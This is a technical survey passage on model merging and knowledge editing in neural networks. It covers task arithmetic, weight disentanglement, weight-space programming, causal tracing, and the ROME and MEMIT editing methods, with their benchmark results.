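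DARE ("drop and rescale"), a 2024 method by Le Yu and colleagues, sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by $1-p$, so that the expected change to every weight stays the same. Yu and colleagues could often delete 90 per cent of a vector's entries, and sometimes 99 per cent, without much loss of ability. At 90 per cent, two vectors both change a given weight only 1 per cent of the time, so they rarely collide. However, the average over many random draws is still the plain sum, 0.2 in the example above. DARE therefore spreads the two tasks over different weights but has no rule for which task should prevail. Developers can apply TIES-Merging afterwards.

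### Changing the model only where the task applies

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* explains successful addition by assuming that different task vectors lie in approximately orthogonal subspaces, but orthogonality alone does not guarantee that the tasks won't interfere. For example, a tiny network might compute $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, with both weights equal to 1. Task A raises $w_1$ by 1 and task B raises $w_2$ by 1, so their vectors, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are orthogonal and change different weights. Each vector alone doubles the output, but together they quadruple it, so a model fine-tuned for A gives different answers once B is added.

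Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore set a condition on what the model computes. If $D_i$ is the set of inputs that belong to task $i$, then ideally

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x\in D_i,\\ f(x;\ \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.}\end{cases}$$

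Each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. "Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" calls this property weight disentanglement and presents it as the crucial reason task arithmetic works.

Real models meet the condition only approximately. To measure the deviation for two tasks, researchers count how often the model with both vectors gives a different prediction from the model with only the relevant one:

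$$\xi(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Pr_{x\in D_t}\big[f(x;\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda_t\tau_t) \neq f(x;\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2)\big]$$

If adding the satellite vector changes 5 per cent of the predictions for digits and adding the digits vector changes 3 per cent of the predictions for satellite photographs, the error is 0.08.

Linearised models meet the condition better. A linearised model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

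$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \tau) = f(x;\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \tau\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. In the tiny network, the linearised output is $x$ with neither vector, $2x$ with either one and $3x$ with both. Each vector now adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, because the approximation leaves out the product of the two changes. This removes one source of interference, but vector B still changes the output on task A's inputs unless $\tau_B\cdot\nabla_\theta f$ is zero there.

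Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that fine-tuning linearised versions of CLIP increased weight disentanglement and made task arithmetic work substantially better. They also found that ordinary fine-tuned models do not behave like linearised ones. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Favero (2025) therefore argues that task arithmetic is not a consequence of linear fine-tuning. Something else must keep the tasks apart in an ordinary network, and the evidence suggests that it is pre-training.

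### How much pre-training contributes

CLIP is pre-trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) tested whether other kinds of pre-training also produce weight disentanglement, using image models without a text component. These models can choose only from a fixed list of classes and need a separate output layer for each task. The researchers trained this layer first, then froze it and fine-tuned the rest of the network.

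All the models showed low disentanglement error near their original weights, so Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is a general result of pre-training. It was strongest in CLIP and weaker in two models that had learned from images without labels or captions. The results for adding all eight task vectors are less encouraging. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for networks of the same size.

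| Pre-training | Output layer only | Separate models | Vectors added | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, 1,000 classes | 72.1 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 0.05 |
| Labelled images, about 21,000 classes | 80.7 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 0.05 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 62.8 | 84.5 | 63.1 | 0.05 |
| Matching views of the same image (DINO) | 82.2 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 86.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 0.10 |

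The combined DINO model keeps 91 per cent of the separate models' accuracy, but it contains none of the vectors, because the best strength for DINO was zero. Its accuracy comes entirely from the eight output layers, which take much less compute to train. The other models trained without captions gain at most 1.7 points in the table, and CLIP gains 3.5. Hazimeh and colleagues recommend training only the output layers as a low-compute alternative when the list of tasks is fixed.

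These results also weaken the evidence for disentanglement. The error is zero in every network at a strength of zero, and it usually stays small when the vectors change the network only slightly. A low error is therefore evidence of disentanglement only at strengths where each vector improves its own task. For most of these models, the best strength was 0.05, a twentieth of the change made by fine-tuning. The larger gain in CLIP is better evidence that some kinds of pre-training keep tasks separate in a useful way.

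### A stricter test of the analogy

Ilharco and colleagues compared the model edited by analogy with the original model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* added a control that uses only one of the vectors in the formula. A model fine-tuned on sketches of dogs may recognise sketches of lions better simply because it has seen sketches, in which case the other two vectors are unnecessary.

The experiment used DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object, each in several styles. In the first version, the two styles were photographs and sketches, and the objects were split into two arbitrary halves. The second version, meant to make the analogy easier, used photographs and paintings, which look more alike, and separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Each of the four combinations of style and object group served once as the missing task, in six image models. The table gives the average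 accuracy on the missing task in per cent.

| Change to the model | Photographs and sketches | Photographs and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.99 | 87.88 |
| Missing objects in the other style | 90.63 | 88.47 |
| Other objects in the missing style | 90.80 | 88.70 |
| Full analogy | 90.90 | 88.61 |
| Analogy without the subtraction | 91.05 | 88.88 |
| Fine-tuning on the missing task | 92.17 | 90.76 |

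The full analogy improved on the original model by 0.91 points in the first version and 0.73 in the second, slightly less than the gains of 0.95 and 0.91 from choosing the better single vector for each task and model. Without the subtraction, the analogy beat the better single vector by 0.11 and 0.09 points, far less than the margin of error. Doubling the strength of the analogy made accuracy lower than the original model's.

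The subtraction, which makes the formula an analogy rather than a sum, did not help here. However, there was little room for improvement, since even fine-tuning on the missing task gained only two to three points. The vectors also came from LoRA fine-tuning with a rank of 4, and a larger change to the weights might carry more information about style. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out useful analogies elsewhere, but a gain over the original model isn't enough to prove that an analogy is useful. Ilharco's 3.4-point gain was measured against the original model, so a single vector might have done as well.

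### Filtering a weight vector through activation features

A fine-tuned model's weight vector contains many changes unrelated to the task. If weight vectors and activation vectors represented a task along the same directions, researchers could use activation vectors to remove those changes. Sparse autoencoders provide labelled directions in activation space. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried to keep only the part of a weight vector that lies along features related to mathematics.

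Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems. They selected 14 of its 34 layers in which some feature was at least four times as active on number theory as on other subjects. In these layers, they added either the whole weight change or only its projection onto the directions of the relevant features. The projection kept at most 3.5 per cent of the change's length, which they describe as losing about 97 per cent of the modification's energy.

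| Change to the model | Number theory | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Whole vector in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 58.1% |
| Projected vector in 14 layers | 33.9% | 62.1% |
| Whole vector in 14 layers | 39.4% | 67.0% |

The whole vector in the selected layers significantly improved performance in five of seven mathematical subjects, but the projected vector improved it in none. A catalogue with 16 times as many features didn't help. Lei and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are useful for choosing layers but not for filtering weight changes. They argue that this is because features describe how a model represents information, while a weight vector describes changes to its computations.

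The 97 per cent loss is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. An activation in this model has 2,560 entries. A projection onto $k$ randomly chosen directions would keep, on average, about

$$\sqrt{k/2560}$$

of the length of a change that has no special relation to them. The best projected version has the label "rank-3", and for $k = 3$ the formula gives 3.4 per cent. If the label means that Lei and colleagues projected onto three directions, the loss is what anyone would expect from keeping three dimensions out of 2,560. It would show that the features have no special alignment with the weight change, but not that the two kinds of space are incompatible. Projecting onto equally many random directions would settle this.

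The number theory result also does not clearly separate the two methods. The gap between 33.9 and 39.4 per cent falls just short of significance by the test that Lei and colleagues use. The case for the whole vector depends on its advantage across several subjects.

### Language models that write a task into weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described a different way to change weights, called weight-space programming. A capable language model directly rewrites some of a smaller model's weights, without gradient descent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing about 0.016 per cent of its weights. The edit mainly stopped the smaller model from getting stuck in repetitive reasoning.

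Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran the same search three times. One edit changed 1,023 numbers and gained 29.5 points, while another changed about a million numbers in the same matrix and gained 5 points. On a larger, 9-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most about three points. In 6 of 16 searches over various tests, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. The method can find very small, effective changes, but not reliably. The largest gains came from models that did poorly to begin with.

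These edits repaired general abilities. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) instead asked editors to install simple tasks in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The tasks were of the kind used to study in-context task vectors, such as antonyms, capitals and doubling a number. The editors were Astra, two Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each received 16 examples but no information about task vectors, and could run the small model at most 50 times.

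In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was nevertheless to write the in-context task vector into the weights. It measured how the examples changed the activation at the end of the prompt and stored that difference, $v$, in the MLP layers. In its simplest form, this takes a single hidden unit. An MLP in this model computes

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{silu}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big),$$

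where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The editor chooses a direction $k$ that recognises the end of a prompt in the required format. It writes $\alpha k$ into the unit's rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, and $v/(\alpha\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha))$ into its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. The unit then adds

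$$\frac{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha\,k\cdot x)\;(k\cdot x)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\;v.$$

The unit adds exactly $v$ when $k\cdot x = 1$ and nothing when $k\cdot x = 0$. With a large $\alpha$ and $k\cdot x = 0.1$, it adds about 1 per cent of $v$, so ordinary text passes through almost unchanged.

Finished edits averaged between 88.5 and 93.0 per cent accuracy, depending on the editor. Putting 16 examples in the prompt gave 89.3 per cent, and several kinds of fine-tuning gave 86.5 to 88.2 per cent. One editor's average fell to 80.5 per cent when unfinished runs were included. The editors had an advantage because they knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples, some of which appeared in the hidden test. When they could use only the 16 examples, Gemini still nearly matched fine-tuning, at 85.8 per cent, but Astra dropped to 81.0 per cent. In 95 runs the editor mentioned task vectors or function vectors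 by name, so it was applying published research rather than rediscovering the mechanism.

The edits worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. When Skianis and Likas rephrased it as a question and answer, the accuracy of one editor's changes fell to 13 per cent, while worked examples in the prompt still gave 89 per cent accuracy. Telling the editor that it would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across those four from 32 to 78 per cent, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

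Two edits made separately also rarely worked together in one model, probably because the units respond to the format of a prompt rather than its task. Their median activation was 6.1 on the task they were written for, 4.0 on other tasks and zero on ordinary text. A model with units for both antonyms and capitals would therefore add both vectors to every prompt in the format those tasks share. In terms of weight disentanglement, the edit leaves unrelated inputs alone but interferes with other tasks. An editor that wrote two tasks jointly matched fine-tuning on both.

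Subtracting the original weights from the edited weights gives a weight task vector. In these runs, it contains an in-context task vector as a column of one matrix, so an activation vector can become part of a weight vector. But a weight edit can also make a model perform a task without reproducing the in-context task vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, edits for doubling a number and for adding seven reached 100 per cent accuracy, although the shift they caused in the activations was almost at right angles to the shift caused by examples in the prompt.

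Fine-tuned models resembled in-context learning more closely. After the last layer, their activation shifts had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82 with the shift from in-context examples. However, many different weight vectors can produce nearly the same behaviour on a task. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* compared pairs of fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. The weight changes had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.24, while the changes in how strongly the models matched images with descriptions agreed at 0.93 to 0.97. To find out whether a weight vector and an in-context task vector do the same thing, researchers therefore have to compare their effects on activations and outputs.

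## How is a single fact located and rewritten?

A weight task vector changes how a model handles a whole task. To correct one wrong or outdated fact, developers want a much smaller change, so they need to know which weights help the model recall that fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding such weights, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing them. The paper describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle.

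### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that corrupts the subject with random noise. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so little information about the subject survives. They then restore the clean run's activation at each token and layer, one at a time. The indirect effect of an activation is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, here "Seattle", as in Todd's search for attention heads.

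Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted ones, a loss of about 19 percentage points. These are the largest average effects they found:

| Restored activations | Position | Peak effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream in one layer | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
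| MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 |

The first row was surprising because restoring a single vector at the end of "Needle", less than a third of the way through the model, brought back almost half of the lost probability. (The paper's appendix gives an average of 15.0 per cent after restoration, which would make the effect 6.5 points.) Activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from them.

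Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the other rows use ten layers at once. The information seems to build up over several layers.

Another experiment tested whether the MLPs at the subject's last token are needed. The researchers restored the residual stream there as before, but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Keeping the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not cause this loss. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

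Some facts are exceptions to the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the information about the company's headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi", and restoring activations at "Electric" had little effect. Meng and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of noise, but Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the sharp peak depends on using noise at all.

The pattern also varies between models. It was similar in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a larger difference in models based on Qwen, where the earliest attention layers contributed more to recalling facts than the MLPs did. The assumption behind editing MLP layers therefore fits some model families better than others.

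### Treating a layer as a memory

In its last step, an MLP multiplies a vector $k$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. At the last token of "Space Needle", $k$ depends mainly on the subject. Meng and colleagues call $k$ the key and $Wk$ the value, which is the information the layer supplies about that subject. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600.

The idea that a matrix can store pairs of keys and values dates from the 1970s. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), by David Bau and others, used it to change what an image generator draws. If a new key is at right angles to all earlier keys, adding the product of the new value and the new key to the matrix stores the pair without affecting the others. Real keys overlap, so ROME needs a formula that limits changes to the other pairs when it edits a fact, for example to make the model place the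 Space Needle in Paris.

1. To find the key $k$, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with "The Space Needle" and averages the input to $W$ at the last token. This makes the key less dependent on the words before the name.
2. To find the new value $v^*$, it replaces the MLP's output at that token with an adjustable vector. Gradient descent then changes this vector until "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "The Space Needle is in". A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model continues to treat it as a tower. The weights stay the same during this step.
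3. To store the fact, it replaces $W$ with a matrix $W'$ for which $W'k = v^*$.

Many matrices meet this condition, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the old pairs least. Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and those of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that $W$ already stores these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, which means that

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

The new matrix should minimise the same error, $\lVert W'K - V\rVert^2$, but with the added condition $W'k = v^*$. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

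$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$, or

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

The condition $W'k = v^*$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the complete formula is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The factor $v^* - Wk$ is the difference between the value we want and the layer's current output. The matrix $C$ describes how strongly the old keys point in each direction. Nobody knows which keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. They used every kind of token, not just names. The estimate only has to be right up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels in the formula.

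### A worked example

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, and let the key for the Space Needle be $k = (1,0)$. The layer now returns $(1,0)$ for this key, and we want it to return $v^* = (0,1)$. The difference is $(-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

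The key $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, so it still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$, which used to give $(0.6,0.8)$, now gives $(0,1.4)$, because it overlaps with the edited key by 0.6 and so receives 60 per cent of the change.

An edit can leak to similar subjects. Suppose the first entry of the output favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Before the edit, the output for another Seattle landmark with the key $(0.8,0.6)$ would have favoured Seattle. After the edit, it is $(0,1.4)$, which favours Paris.

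The matrix $C$ decides which keys the leak affects most. Let the edited key be $(1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each receive half of the change. If old keys point more strongly in the first direction, for instance

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

then $(1,0)$ receives only 20 per cent of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 80 per cent. ROME thus protects directions that are common in ordinary text and puts more of the change into rare ones.

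The formula is exact if $W$ is the best least-squares fit to the facts it stores, but nothing in a language model's training ensures this. So the evidence that ROME works has to come from experiments.

The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, it can change all of the roughly 10 million numbers in the matrix, which make up less than 1 per cent of the model's weights, but 8,000 numbers are enough to describe the update. This structure also makes an edit easier to find, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how it can help identify the edited layer.

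The formula requires only a matrix with keys and values, so it also applies outside transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tested it on several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the peak of the MLP effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit. Some users skip the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used ROME on a software package's default layer.

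### Three scores for an edit

An edit that makes the model answer "Paris" to one exact prompt may have taught it very little, and an edit that moves every landmark to Paris has done too much. Researchers therefore score edits in three ways:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- Paraphrase generalisation is the same share on reworded prompts.
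- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar, unedited subjects on which the correct answer is still more probable than the new one.

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for these tests. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, usually two paraphrases, and up to ten specificity prompts about similar subjects. One record changes American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. One of its paraphrases starts with an unrelated sentence about wildlife, then asks for Snow's position in different words. Its specificity prompts ask about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr.

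The similar subjects matter because an edit is most likely to affect them unintentionally. An older test, zsRE, checks a random unrelated fact instead. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 per cent of those correctly before any edit and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after edits with seven different methods, so the test could hardly distinguish edits that changed only the intended fact from edits that also affected similar subjects.

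On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues compared ROME with MEND and two kinds of fine-tuning. Both kinds of fine-tuning change only the MLP weights of one layer, and the constrained version also limits how far each weight can move. MEND is a separate network trained to turn the gradient from one example into a weight change. The table gives the scores in per cent for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

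| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Every method in the table could insert the new answer. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave that answer for many similar subjects, and constrained fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME did well on both tests. Its specificity of 75.4 per cent was only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model, which already got some facts about similar subjects wrong. In the larger GPT-J, ROME scored 99.1 per cent on paraphrases and 78.9 per cent on specificity. Constrained fine-tuning matched that specificity but scored only 47.9 per cent on paraphrases.

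These scores compare only two probabilities, so a model could pass by making "Paris" slightly more likely than "Seattle" even if a third answer is more likely than both. This is unlikely to explain ROME's result, because on paraphrases the new answer was on average 62.7 percentage points more probable than the old one with ROME, compared with 28.9 points with constrained fine-tuning.

The text a model generates after an edit can show problems that the three scores miss. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game "Sonic Drift 2", GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and the second term in their search for $v^*$ is meant to prevent it. An edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine worked as intended. GPT-2 XL wrote about him as a physician and still described the physicist Robert Millikan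 as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts after 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency had shown almost no difference.

ROME stores a fact in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may not name the Space Needle when a prompt starts with Paris and asks for a landmark, and changing that takes a second edit. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) object in *COMPKE* that tests like CounterFact mainly check whether a model can repeat the inserted fact, so high scores don't show whether it can reason with that fact.

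### Writing thousands of facts at once

ROME takes about two seconds to edit a fact in GPT-2 XL, but a developer updating a model may need to change thousands. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), largely the same team that developed ROME applied it repeatedly to GPT-J. ROME worked well for up to 10 facts, but its performance began to deteriorate at 32.

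Their own method, MEMIT, calculates the change for all the facts together. It also drops ROME's strict condition that every new key must give exactly its new value. Instead, it minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $M_1$ the new values, the change to a layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = (M_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

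Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the old pairs get. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$, as if the layer already held 15,000 typical keys.

In the earlier example, with $W$ and $C_0$ equal to the identity and the single new pair $k = (1,0)$ and $v^* = (0,1)$, MEMIT compromises by making only half of the change, so the key gives $(0.5,0.5)$. If $C_0$ is a quarter of the identity, the key gives $(0.2,0.8)$. In GPT-J, a larger $\lambda$ likewise improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and paraphrase generalisation.

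*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) argues that ROME and MEMIT have the same two aims, preserving old pairs and storing new ones, and differ only in how strictly they enforce the second. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), a study of editing Llama 3, describes the two aims in the same way. The *Unified Framework* also introduces EMMET, which edits many facts at once but keeps ROME's strict condition. EMMET performed about as well as MEMIT, which suggests that MEMIT's ability to store so many facts doesn't come from its softer condition.

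### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers so that no single matrix changes very much. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown that the MLPs play the strongest role.

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds the residual-stream vector $z$ at the subject's last token, after layer 8, that makes the model give the new answer.
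2. Starting at layer 3, MEMIT measures the gap between $z$ and the current vector after layer 8. It changes the MLP matrix of layer 3 so that the layer contributes a sixth of this gap.
3. It runs the edited model again, because a change in one layer alters the activations in all later ones. Layer 4 then gets a fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left.

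If the gap has a length of 6 and each of the six layers contributes its full share, each adds 1. If layer 3 adds only 0.4, a gap of 5.6 remains, and layer 4's target rises to 1.12. Later layers therefore make up for some of the shortfall from earlier ones. In tests with different sets of layers, editing more of the middle layers improved all three scores.

The table shows the results after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Fluency here measures how varied the model's word sequences are, so repetitive text scores lower.

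| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's scores are all close to 50 per cent, which is what a model would get by ranking the two answers at random. The edits seem to have destroyed the old facts without storing the new ones. MEND's high specificity is misleading because its scores barely differ from those of the unedited model. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but made the model write repetitive text.

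MEMIT stored nearly all the facts and kept the text fluent, but specificity fell by almost 10 points. On GPT-NeoX, MEMIT reached 97.2 per cent efficacy and 82.2 per cent on paraphrases, but specificity fell further, from 81.6 to 70.8 per cent. So even the better method damages a noticeable share of what the model knew about similar subjects.

The zsRE test is stricter about the new facts because the correct answer must be the model's top prediction. After 10,000 edits that inserted true facts, GPT-J gave the right answer to 96.7 per cent of the original questions and 89.7 per cent of the paraphrases, up from about 26 per cent for both.

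Meng and colleagues also tried two practical updates. They inserted the November 2022 US election results, and the edits scored 100 per cent on efficacy and 94 per cent on paraphrases. They then taught GPT-J which constellations 289 stars belong to, which raised its accuracy from 53 to 86 per cent. The second result shows that high CounterFact scores don't guarantee near-perfect accuracy in a specialised subject.

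MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to store 10,000 facts in GPT-J, while fine-tuning took 29 minutes. Most of MEMIT's time went into computing the vectors $z$ one after another, but developers could compute them in parallel.

The comparison with ROME partly reflects the difference between editing facts in one batch and editing them in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, and MEMIT's specificity also declined steadily.

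## Does a rewritten fact behave like a learned one?

Suppose an edit makes Lyon the capital of France. Anyone who learned this as a fact would change other answers too, such as saying that the Rhône and the Saône meet in the French capital. They would still say that the Louvre is in Paris and that France uses the euro. CounterFact doesn't test these consequences.

A fact edited with ROME may not carry over to questions that don't name its subject. To edit the capital of France, ROME changes what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream when the model processes the name "France". Answering "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is?" requires the same fact, but the question doesn't contain that name, so the key that triggers the edit may never occur in the edited layer.

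### Following an edit to its consequences

Two tests from 2023 examine the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, checks whether those consequences appear in the model's answers and whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, uses questions that chain several facts, such as who is married to the US president after an edit has changed the president. Most chains combine one edited fact with facts the model could already state correctly.

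Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran the RippleEdits benchmark with 100 edits per method. The table gives the share of correct answers. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT. The method in the last row puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | GPT-J: consequences | GPT-J: other facts | Qwen2.5-7B: consequences | Qwen2.5-7B: other facts |
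|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| ROME | 16.6% | 6.3% | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0% | 8.2% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| New fact in the prompt | 45.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 40.8% |

Both models correctly inferred almost half of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but about a sixth after a ROME edit. The models can therefore draw many of these inferences, but the edit doesn't supply the fact in a form they can use. Editing also made Qwen less accurate on other facts about the same subjects.

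The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Singh is an independent researcher, and some of the paper's results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. For single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, Singh reports that ROME succeeded 20 per cent of the time, while Meng and colleagues reported 100 per cent. Singh's scoring is stricter, because the new answer has to appear in the generated text, but a difference in how ROME was set up may also have contributed.

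COMPKE, by Cheng and colleagues, uses harder questions. There are 11,924 of them, involving lists of answers to which an edit can add items or from which it can delete them. For example, one edit adds San Francisco and New York to the filming locations of "Christine", which previously included only Los Angeles. The question asks where both "Christine" and "Pacific Heights" were filmed. "Pacific Heights" was shot in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the correct answer changes from Los Angeles alone to Los Angeles and San Francisco. Accuracy is the average of two scores, in this case one for adding San Francisco and one for keeping Los Angeles. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the number of edits made together.

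| Model and method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ROME | 15.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MEMIT | 22.4 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 24.0 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 28.6 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 16.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 19.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

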